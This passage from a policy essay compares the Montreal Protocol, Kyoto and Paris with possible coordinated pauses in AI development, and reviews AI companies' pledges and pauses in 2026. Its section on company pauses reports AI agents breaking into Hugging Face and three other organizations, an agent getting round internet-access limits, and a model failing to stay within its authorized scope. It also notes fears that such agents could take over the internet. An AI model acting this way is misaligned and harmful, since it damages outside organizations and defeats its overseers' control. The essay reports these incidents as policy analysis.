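The temptation to cheat may also differ. A state that hid extra missiles expected them to make it safer, but a state that secretly trained a dangerous AI system could lose control of it and suffer along with everyone else. If its leaders believed that, they would have less reason to cheat, and weaker monitoring might be enough to satisfy their rivals. If they thought the danger was exaggerated, they would see the system as they would any other decisive weapon, and their rivals would need to watch them at least as closely as the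 superpowers watched each other.

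## What the ozone and climate treaties show

Governments have tried to solve two outwardly similar pollution problems, with opposite results. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, destroy the ozone layer that shields people from ultraviolet light. Carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases warm the climate. Each country gains from its own emissions of either kind, but the gases spread around the world and everyone bears the harm. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries have ended almost all production of CFCs, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066. Greenhouse gas emissions are still close to their record high, more than three decades after governments first agreed to deal with them.

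| | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Paris Agreement, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What members promised | To halve their use of CFCs by 1999, and later to end it | Industrialized countries would cut emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels by 2008–2012 | Each country sets its own pledge and renews it every five years |
| What it needed to take effect | 11 countries with two thirds of world consumption | 55 countries, including industrialized ones with 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions | 55 countries with 55% of world emissions |
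| Penalty for staying out | A ban on trade in CFCs and products containing them | None | None |

### Why countries joined the Montreal Protocol

The United States had a reason to give up CFCs whatever other countries did. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, nearly all from preventing deaths from skin cancer. Making the same cuts alone would still have brought benefits of about $1.4 trillion, more than sixty times the cost. The benefit estimates depend on the value the agency put on each life and on cancers it expected well into the twenty-second century, but even if they were ten times too high, the benefits of acting alone would have exceeded the cost. The United States had already banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, nine years before the treaty.

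Other countries had less to gain, and some could have profited by making CFCs for export after their competitors stopped. The treaty's minimum participation clause partly addressed this problem by ensuring that no member would bear the cost while most of the market continued unchanged.

The ban on trade with non-members did more. Members could not buy CFCs from non-members or, later, sell CFCs to them, and they agreed to stop importing products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Each new member therefore made staying out more expensive for the rest. The ban also kept production from moving to non-members, which would have undone the members' cuts. Barrett and Dannenberg cite it as a good example of the penalties they recommend. The threat was credible because carrying it out would have cost members little, since they made their own CFCs and would soon make the replacements.

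A trade ban alone would have been harsh on poorer countries, which had caused little of the damage. China and India, which together had more than a third of the world's people, would not join without help. In 1990 the members created a fund to pay the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. It would have up to $240 million for the first three years if both countries took part. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries also got ten more years to meet each deadline.

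All this was affordable because substitutes were within reach. DuPont, an American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, earned only about 2% of its revenue from them. It had largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when the threat of regulation faded, and resumed when the threat returned. In 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs. Regulation therefore helped produce the substitutes that kept its own cost low, and companies that gave up CFCs could sell the substitutes to the same customers.

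### How scientists caught illegal CFC-11

Production of CFC-11, used mainly to make insulating foam, should have ended worldwide in 2010. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that its concentration in the air was falling only about half as fast as before. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly 25%, after 2012. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, which pointed to a source in the north.

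Monitoring stations on South Korea's Jeju island and Japan's Hateruma island then narrowed the search by recording spikes of CFC-11 when the wind blew from certain directions. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues combined these readings with models of air movement and traced the gas to eastern China, chiefly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Annual emissions there were about 7,000 tonnes higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, enough to explain at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. Stations elsewhere covered too little of the world to locate the rest. Meanwhile, journalists and environmental investigators had found Chinese foam makers that admitted using the banned gas.

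China's government inspected foam factories and closed illegal plants. By 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes a year, slightly below their level before the rise, and global emissions had dropped by about 18,000 tonnes in a single year.

The scientists needed no permission from China to measure air over Korea and Japan, so this monitoring avoided the trade-off between transparency and security that blocks many arms agreements. However, it took about five years to discover the increase, a delay the ozone layer could survive. Exposure worked without any formal penalty, probably because the culprits were private firms breaking Chinese law and the government gained little from protecting them. A government with as much at stake as the Soviet Union had in its germ programme might not respond the same way.

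### Why the Kyoto Protocol could not hold its members

The Kyoto Protocol set binding limits on greenhouse gas emissions for industrialized countries but not for developing ones. Months before its adoption, the U.S. Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any such treaty. President Clinton signed it but never asked the Senate to approve it, and President Bush rejected it in 2001.

The American calculation was almost the reverse of the one for CFCs. The economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer estimated that Kyoto would cost the United States about $325 billion and bring it about $12 billion in benefits. Most of the benefit from American cuts would have gone to other countries, and rising emissions in developing countries would have offset much of what the treaty achieved. Later research has generally raised estimates of the damage from warming, so the true balance was probably less lopsided,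 but governments at the time had estimates like this one.

The Kyoto treaty also had a minimum participation clause, and it took effect in 2005 after Russia joined. But such a clause only determines when a treaty starts. It doesn't keep members in afterwards, and Kyoto had no trade ban to do that. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall, plus 30%, in the next period. But since each country had to agree to its own next target, it could ask for a looser one to offset the penalty, or refuse a new target altogether.

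Canada's withdrawal showed how weak the Kyoto Protocol's enforcement was. Canada had promised to cut emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but they rose instead. In 2011 it announced that it was leaving, which spared it from buying permits that its environment minister priced at about C$14 billion. Japan and Russia stayed in the treaty but declined targets for the second period, from 2013 to 2020. The second-period targets took legal effect only on 31 December 2020, the day the period ended, because too few countries had approved them earlier.

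Every country that remained bound by its first-period Kyoto target complied, some by buying credits from others. But Russia and much of eastern Europe had targets well above their actual emissions, because their industries had collapsed after 1990. This fits Downs and colleagues' warning that high compliance can reflect undemanding promises.

### What the Paris Agreement changed

The Paris Agreement of 2015 replaced negotiated limits with pledges that each country chooses for itself. A country must submit a pledge and report on its progress, but it faces no penalty for missing its target. Almost every country joined, since joining required little that a government didn't already intend to do.

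The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) measures the result each year. Its latest assessment, from October 2026, put global emissions in 2025 at the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about the same as in 2024 (Carbon Brief, *UNEP*, 2026). The assessment compared the pledges with the cuts needed to minimise how far warming exceeds the agreement's 1.5°C limit and to bring it back below that limit by 2100.

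| Change in emissions from 2025 | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| If countries fully keep their pledges | Down 5–8% | Down 11–15% |
| Needed for the smallest overshoot | Down 18% | Down 45% |

The pledges would leave emissions at about 50 to 52 billion tonnes in 2035, while the safer path requires about 32 billion. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports that current policies lead to 2.8°C of warming by 2100 and the pledges to 2.6°C, or about 2.1°C if countries also meet their longer-term net-zero targets. The gap between pledges and policies now appears smaller than before, largely because UNEP removed the American pledge from its calculations.

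The United States left the Paris Agreement in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again on 27 January 2026, according to Meia Hora's *COP30 fortaleceu multilateralismo, diz Corrêa do Lago* (2026). It is also due to leave the underlying United Nations climate convention in 2027, EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) reports. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, more than any other country's. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026) quotes UNEP as saying that the projection assuming all pledges are fully kept had worsened since the previous year because of the American withdrawal and revised estimates of past emissions.

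In November 2026 the annual climate summit, COP31 in Antalya, ended without an overall agreement. The European Union and several island states rejected a text that didn't mention fossil fuels, while Russia and a group of Arab countries opposed any explicit reference to phasing them out, according to Vasilopoulos in *COP31 Ends Without Climate Agreement as Divisions Deepen Over Fossil Fuels*. Climate summits decide by consensus, so either side could block the other. The European Parliament's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) notes that the collapse has strengthened calls to reform this rule. Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds majority that includes most developed and most developing members can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the new limits bind everyone. Members have in practice reached consensus, but a country considering holding out knows the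 others could outvote it.

Paris still has a reasonable defence, first because no other country has followed the United States out. André Corrêa do Lago, the Brazilian diplomat who presided over the previous summit, told reporters in Antalya that he considered this an indisputable strengthening of international cooperation. Each pledge also stands by itself, so one country's exit does not release the others from theirs. In the coalition model, by contrast, the remaining members cut emissions less when a member leaves.

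Emissions growth has also slowed, from an average of 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% a year since 2016. The Brussels Times' *‘Overshoot is not surrender’* (2026) reports UNEP's findings that renewable energy has boomed since 2015, that coal and oil supply has grown more slowly than forecasters expected, and that climate policies have cut emissions in many places. Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025) reports that projected warming by 2100 was around 3 to 3.5°C when the agreement was adopted, and that UNEP has credited the agreement with a key role in lowering that projection.

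It is hard to tell how much of this Paris caused. Solar panels became far cheaper partly because of German subsidies and Chinese industrial policy that began before 2015, and fossil fuel emissions had already levelled off in 2014 and 2015. The University of Oxford's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) summarizes UNEP's finding that the latest round of pledges had "barely moved the needle" once changes in method and the American withdrawal were taken into account. Paris may have helped by persuading investors that demand for clean energy would last, which would have lowered the cost of clean energy and thus of later pledges. If so, its main achievement was to change the payoffs, since the pledges alone give no country a reason to do more than it wants to.

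### Climate clubs and the border carbon charge

Nordhaus proposed a stronger incentive in a 2015 paper, *Climate Clubs*. Club members would each adopt a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform percentage tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of their carbon content. He simulated fifteen countries and regions, each of which joined if membership left it better off. Without a tariff, the only stable clubs made almost no emissions cuts. With a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few per cent was enough for broad participation. At $100 a tonne, some stayed out even with a 10% tariff, the highest he tried.

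The limit arises because the cost of membership rises faster than the carbon price. If the cost of each additional cut rises steadily, the total cost grows with the square of the price. Raising the price from $25 to $100 then makes membership about sixteen times as expensive, while a given tariff hurts an outsider no more than before. As in Downs and colleagues' trade model, deeper commitments need larger penalties.

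Nordhaus's tariff is also more credible than many punishments, because a large group of importers can gain from a small tariff if foreign sellers lower their prices to keep customers. But he assumed that outsiders would not retaliate with tariffs and that trade law would allow the club's tariff. Either assumption could be wrong, particularly if the outsider is the United States or China.

The European Union's border carbon charge, formally the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, is the nearest thing to a test. Since January 2026 it has applied to imports of iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilizer, hydrogen and electricity. Importers must buy certificates for the carbon emitted in making these goods, at about the price European factories pay for permits, minus any carbon price already paid abroad. The charge starts small because European factories still get most of their permits free.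 For a foreign plant as clean as the European benchmark, it covers 2.5% of emissions in the first year.

Importers do not start buying certificates for their 2026 imports until February 2027, so the first year has provided more evidence about the politics of the charge than about its effect on emissions. At COP31, many developing countries objected to the harm from such trade measures, according to *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026), written for the Third World Network, an advocacy group sympathetic to those countries. To them, the charge looks like a rich market making poorer exporters pay for its climate policy. The Montreal Protocol's fund addressed the same complaint.

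Some signs suggest that Europe's border charge is having its intended effect. In 2025 China extended its carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium, and Turkey passed a law to create one. The border charge gives governments a reason to charge for carbon at home, because they then keep money that Europe would otherwise collect, though China and Turkey had other reasons too.

Even at full strength, the charge would be weaker than Nordhaus's tariff, because it penalizes only the carbon in certain goods rather than all of an outsider's exports. A steelmaker can also send its cleanest output to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, which lowers the charge without lowering emissions. Nordhaus preferred a uniform tariff partly because so little of a country's carbon is in the goods it exports.

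### Why one succeeded and the other has not

Cost explains most of the difference between the ozone and climate treaties. CFCs were used in a limited number of products, and countries could replace them for a tiny fraction of what damage to the ozone layer would have cost. Fossil fuels supply about four fifths of the world's energy, and replacing them means rebuilding power stations, vehicles and factories.

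Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), a third group of gases, replaced CFCs and spare the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 members of the Montreal Protocol agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to phase them down, with help from the fund and a ban on trade with outsiders from 2033. The US Senate approved this amendment in 2022 by 69 votes to 27, with support from American chemical companies that made the replacements. It has never approved binding cuts in carbon dioxide. Cost and industry support can explain why the Senate treated HFCs and carbon dioxide differently, whereas doubts about climate science would apply equally to both.

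The number of producers explains the two treaties' different results better than the number of parties does. Almost 200 countries take part in both efforts. The G20 produces about three quarters of greenhouse gas emissions, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026), so a deal among some twenty governments could have covered most emissions, but they have not made one. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments could end the supply by regulating a short list of factories. Coal, oil and gas have many more producers, and several of them are states that depend on the revenue.

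The ban on trade with countries outside the Montreal Protocol probably explains why every country eventually joined, but not why the treaty began, because the countries that wrote the ban had already decided that CFCs were worth giving up. The ban was easy to threaten for the same reason that the treaty was easy to keep, so we can't fully separate the effect of the threat from the effect of easy compliance. A ban on trade in fossil fuels with countries outside a climate treaty would hurt importers at once, and few would believe the threat.

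Governments signed the ozone treaty in September 1987, before researchers had confirmed that CFCs caused the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which British scientists had reported in 1985. Confirmation came over the following months and helped turn a promise to halve CFC use into a promise to end it. Evidence on climate change has also grown much stronger since 1997, but governments' commitments have not become comparably more ambitious. The ozone negotiators did not know of a sharp threshold either. Barrett and Dannenberg mention evidence that polar ice sheets once tipped at a carbon dioxide concentration somewhere between 350 and 550 parts per million, and in their model a range that wide can prevent cooperation. Countries do not need the threat of a threshold to make them cooperate when restraint is cheap and each country benefits from its own cuts.

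### Which case AI resembles

The most capable AI systems, like CFCs, come from a small number of companies. Nearly all of these companies are in the United States and China, and they depend on even fewer chip suppliers. A limit on AI would affect a few governments and perhaps a dozen companies, whereas thousands of firms extract or burn fossil fuels.

In terms of private profit, AI is closer to fossil fuels than to CFCs. CFCs made up 2% of DuPont's revenue, and the company could recover some of that by selling substitutes. For companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, more capable models are the main business. Google and Meta have other large sources of income, but they too have invested heavily in the expectation that AI will keep improving. The AI equivalent of a CFC substitute would be a system that customers found equally useful and that developers could show to be safe, and nobody has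 one for the most advanced capabilities. A pause would still cost AI developers less than a ban on fossil fuels would cost an oil company. They would lose growth and perhaps their lead, but they would keep most of their present revenue because they could go on selling their existing models.

The defence of Paris is harder to apply to AI. Partial cooperation on climate is worth having because warming of 2.6°C is much less harmful than 3.5°C, and a country that leaves adds to the damage without cancelling what the others have achieved. Voluntary safety commitments that each AI company writes for itself could help in the same way with ordinary accidents, but not with a disaster that any one developer could cause. The danger of such a disaster also weakens the incentive that led the United States to act first on CFCs. US cuts protected Americans whatever other countries did. A developer or state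 that stops alone protects itself in this way only if its own systems were a large part of the danger.

Detection would also have to be faster. A five-year delay, as with CFC-11, would be far longer than any response window in Gan's model of a pause, and training an AI model leaves no chemical trace that a neighbouring country can sample.

Countries that agreed to limit advanced AI could put pressure on some outsiders by denying them chips, cloud computing and customers, which most countries could not easily replace. But a trade ban would have the least force against the United States and China, which are best able to do without other countries' trade. The Montreal Protocol took effect with the United States and the main European producers already inside, and then made it costly for everyone else to stay out. An AI agreement built this way would need a minimum participation clause that named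 the United States and China, because enforcing any penalty on outsiders would depend on their help.

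## What AI companies have done

Companies can slow down without a treaty. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted a public, verifiable pause that included all the main developers, and they wanted governments to impose one if the companies didn't act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk. No leading company paused. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but he was correcting an early draft of the letter, and OpenAI kept building on GPT-4. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July.

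This outcome fits all three of the two-developer games. Even in an assurance game, developers need confidence that their rivals will pause too, and an open letter gave them little. Some developers also thought a pause would be useless. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that pausing "made little sense" in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the risks of stronger ones.

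### Promises with conditions

Later in 2023, Alaga and Schuett proposed in *Coordinated Pausing* that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause some research and notify the others, who would pause related work too. They would all resume once suitable precautions were in place. The scheme could rest on public pressure, a contract between developers, a shared auditor or the law.

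Developers who disagree about how near the danger is could still agree to this scheme, because those who think it is distant would expect to stop rarely. A developer that reported a bad result would also fall less far behind if its rivals had to stop too. But the scheme gives the leading developer a reason to choose easy tests and a trailing one a reason to report alarming results. Rivals may therefore distrust each other's results, as in the model of early warnings described above.

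Companies instead adopted policies of their own. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models whenever it could not put the required safeguards in place in time, whatever its competitors did. OpenAI published a similar framework that December. Both companies later made their promises depend on their rivals. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause and would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

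Anthropic's condition has some logic. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that is behind makes nobody safer by stopping, while a firm well ahead can reduce the danger and still keep its lead. But if every leading company followed this rule while they were nearly level, none would have to pause. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei has written that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

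In June 2026 Anthropic made another conditional pledge, to slow down if every rival did the same. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary from Tech Trenches, argues that Anthropic will never have to keep the pledge because some rival will always refuse to slow down. The pledge gives every rival a veto, as a minimum participation clause does when it requires everyone to join.

### What the companies stopped in 2026

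In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition for an international framework to pace AI development. According to the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition. The endorsements committed neither company to slowing down. The signatures are more informative because they showed executives that many of the people who would have to carry out a slowdown would welcome one.

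The same month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had breached three outside organizations during badly configured tests. Most of the later pauses followed incidents like these. The details below come mainly from the companies' own posts, including OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, and from reports by Reuters and the Associated Press.

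| Company and month | What it stopped | For how long | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) aimed at models for release | Two weeks | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | The same attack |
| Anthropic, August | External cybersecurity evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks | Its models had breached three organizations |
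| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | Until it was confident in additional safeguards | An agent had got round limits on its internet access |
| OpenAI, September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |

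OpenAI's executives later wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that the September pause came at "a real competitive cost". That is plausible, but a company whose agents attack other firms has reasons to stop that are unrelated to its rivals. It may face lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, and a system that ignores its instructions is of limited use to it. A pause after an incident is therefore weak evidence that a company would hold back when the danger falls mostly on other people.

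Rivals' behavior while OpenAI was holding back would be better evidence. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, and Anthropic released two new models on 9 November. So neither company responded to OpenAI's pause by stopping its own releases. But a company may finish training a model months before releasing it, so these releases don't show whether Google or Anthropic trained faster, slower or at the same speed during the pause.

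Withholding a release is also a different kind of restraint from stopping a training run. In October, Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches. Holding back a model costs revenue and keeps it away from people who would misuse it. But the company can still use the model internally to build the next one, and rivals know less about how far ahead the company is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, that uncertainty makes pacing harder to sustain.

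### An appeal to rivals

On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, for two reasons. He said AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He also feared that within six to twelve months, a group of agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety research before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

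Amodei's plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek cooperation with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Amodei described the second as partly "legally challenging", and the September statements have led to a lawsuit.

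The offer to admit evaluators, unlike the pauses after incidents, was an attempt to draw in rivals, and it partly worked. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, according to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*. Musk posted "Dario is right". But Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a model, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

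Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators, and OpenAI promised to match it. This is the clearest case in this record of one company taking a step and another following, and it would make secret racing harder. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller concession than slowing down, and neither company has fully done it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that the evaluators have not received the full access they were promised, partly because the companies have intellectual property to protect. Coe and Vaynman found the same obstacle in arms control, though here it arose with evaluators the companies had invited themselves.

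Amodei also hopes to spread good practice without any agreement. When someone takes a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few such conversations, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. If so, Anthropic is changing its rivals' payoffs, because they now lose staff if they neglect safety. thezvi points out that candidates may praise a practice mainly to seem a good fit for Anthropic. Competition for staff also favours precautions that researchers like, and they may not like one that keeps them from working on the most advanced models.

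On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, none of which would by itself slow a company down. No court can enforce the accord, and the Associated Press reported that the companies would police themselves. Companies that had shown little interest in pacing signed it, perhaps for the same reason that almost every country joined the Paris Agreement. The accord is shallow by Downs and colleagues' standard, so full compliance would prove little.

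### The statements of 30 November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned from voluntary steps to legislation, arguing that one company that ignored voluntary standards could endanger the public. He asked for mandatory risk assessments, independent tests, embedded evaluators, and power for regulators to block models whose safeguards lagged behind their capabilities. He also proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before developers could use a much more capable model to improve the next generation.

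He also reported that Anthropic had unilaterally delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The company wanted to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued, that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than a hundred others, and that it would extend the delay if its safeguards were still inadequate in January. Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the decision, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

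This is the strongest example of unilateral restraint in the record. If Anthropic's nearest rival is three months behind, a six-week delay could erase up to half of Anthropic's lead, though continuing research would recover some of that. Anthropic's February policy required it to pause only if it had a significant lead, so if the leading companies are as close as Amodei says, Anthropic has done more than it promised.

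The delay is less impressive as an attempt to get rivals to pause too. Rivals can only respond to a pause they know about, and Anthropic first disclosed this one on 26 October, among the risk factors in the prospectus for its stock market listing. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the company also presents its voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. A rival deciding whether to follow would want to know how long the measures will last.

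Anthropic is also trying out a shorter waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. If a company finishes such a model every four months, a 14-day wait covers about 12% of the time, and a wait of 60 to 90 days covers 50% to 75%. The actual slowdown would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research at the company.

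OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours after Amodei's essay. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested limits on how far AI may surpass people, and said these limits could rise as safeguards improve. Companies would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each capability threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future, and asked every other leading developer to make the same commitment.

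The proposal builds on a 22 November essay in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for shared measures of progress, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI favours using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as unsure of each next piece of text as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely options, so lower figures are better.

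Perplexity is hard to compare between companies because their models divide text into pieces differently. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a passage, and the natural logarithm of that probability is −3,900. If one model divides the passage into 1,300 pieces, its perplexity is e³, or about 20. If the other divides it into 1,500, its perplexity is e^2.6, or about 13, although it predicts the passage no better. Companies could solve this by agreeing on a test passage and measuring perplexity per character. It is harder to account for gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, which Pachocki acknowledges perplexity misses, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). If companies agreed to limit perplexity alone, they could compete through those techniques, as navies competed in cruisers after the Washington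 treaty limited battleships.

A common measure would still help, because companies that want to stop together need to agree on where to stop, and a published number gives them something to negotiate over. But an agreed limit differs from the known threshold in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, where a group that fell short suffered the loss for certain. A company that crossed an agreed limit might suffer nothing. It would keep to the limit only if it feared the danger beyond it, or expected its rivals or a regulator to respond. InfoCom notes that OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce the limits.

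Altman and Brockman also wrote that OpenAI was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. If so, public agreement in September had not given OpenAI the assurance it would need to treat pacing as a joint effort.

### Could a few executives simply agree?

In *An easy coordination problem?*, written months before these exchanges, the AI Impacts researcher Katja Grace (2026) questions the common view that coordination is nearly impossible. Altman, Musk, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, have all said that AI poses a huge danger. They are rich, powerful and clever, and one of them has won a world team championship at Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation. Grace asks whether, if they talked and decided they all wanted to pause, they would really fail to win over the other people they needed or to work out verification.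 She accepts that they would also need China's leader, but asks what would prevent them from talking to him or offering him something he wants.

Her questions are useful because anyone who blames "the race" has to name a particular obstacle to answer them. Investors are an obvious one. A founder may keep power only while the company keeps growing, and a chief executive who gave up that growth might lose the job to someone who wouldn't. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on 19 November, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), so it now answers to many more shareholders. But it had warned them in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue, and they bought the shares anyway. Investors may tolerate a delay of weeks, but nobody has yet tested whether they would tolerate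 a delay of years.

Staff can also defy the people formally in charge. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Researchers who wanted to keep building could use the same threat against an executive who paused. The July letter suggests that many would not do so, at least if all the companies paused together, because moving to a competitor would then not let them keep building.

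New companies could fill the gap left by a pause. Musk, for example, signed the 2023 letter and founded a competitor within months. But a new company needs enormous numbers of advanced chips and time to put them to use, so this is a weak objection to a pause of a few months and a much stronger one to a pause of several years.

Amodei gives most weight to foreign rivals. In his November essay he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. Freedom Bunker reports that he puts the American lead over Chinese models at up to six to twelve months. If that is right, American companies could pause together for a few months and probably still be ahead. Chinese competition is therefore a better argument against a long pause without China than against any pause at all.

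Amodei, at least, does not want a pause, although Grace's argument assumes that the executives want one and merely fail to arrange it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes his two other reasons for rejecting a pause, which are that AI will bring great benefits and that he believes companies can build it safely. thezvi would like him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If he wouldn't, his main disagreement with Grace is about whether to stop, and better coordination wouldn't settle it.

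Confidence in one's own safety work can also turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier assurance game, a disaster lowers each developer's payoff by 10. If each developer believes that its own racing carries only a 4% chance of disaster while its rival's still carries 20%, racing alone seems to be worth 4 − 0.4 = 3.6, more than the 3 from pausing together. Each would then race even if sure that the other would pause. If the two risks are independent, joint racing carries a risk of about 23% and is worth about −1.3, which is still better than the −2 from pausing while the other races. Both therefore race, although both fear the result and would prefer to pause together. Executives could not fix this by meeting unless they also accepted a binding agreement or changed their minds about whose work was dangerous.

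By the end of September the executives had done some of what Grace suggested. They had agreed in public that AI needed pacing, and the heads of all four companies she had in mind, or of their parent companies, had signed the same accord. So a failure to communicate probably isn't holding them back.

### Evidence that companies supply about themselves

Nearly everything known about these pauses comes from the companies that made them. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. A company that was short of chips or behind schedule could describe an ordinary delay in the same words. The prospectus is stronger evidence than the essay, because a company risks legal penalties for misleading investors. But in the prospectus Anthropic said only that it had delayed pretraining "for more than a month".

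Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines. The rise does not prove that the delay cost little, because investors had been able to read about it for a month. An index provider was also adding the shares to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy them.

OpenAI's figures have a similar weakness. It now publishes how its models' perplexity has changed over time, but outsiders cannot verify the numbers because they come from the company's internal code, according to InfoCom. Amodei conceded the general problem in his September essay, writing that Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models' risks, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026) singles out this line in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. Compulsory reports might not solve this problem. Anthropic has already written one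 safety framework to satisfy a California law and kept a separate policy, which thezvi takes as a sign that companies will submit one document to regulators and follow another.

Commercial motives also make the companies' proposals hard to interpret, because a company would ask for rules that bind everyone whether it sincerely wanted joint restraint or wanted to slow its competitors. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who argues that only the established laboratories can afford the lawyers such rules require and that these laboratories would end up writing the rules. Amodei's proposal would exempt smaller companies, which answers part of this objection, but a newcomer would come under the rules just as it became a serious competitor.

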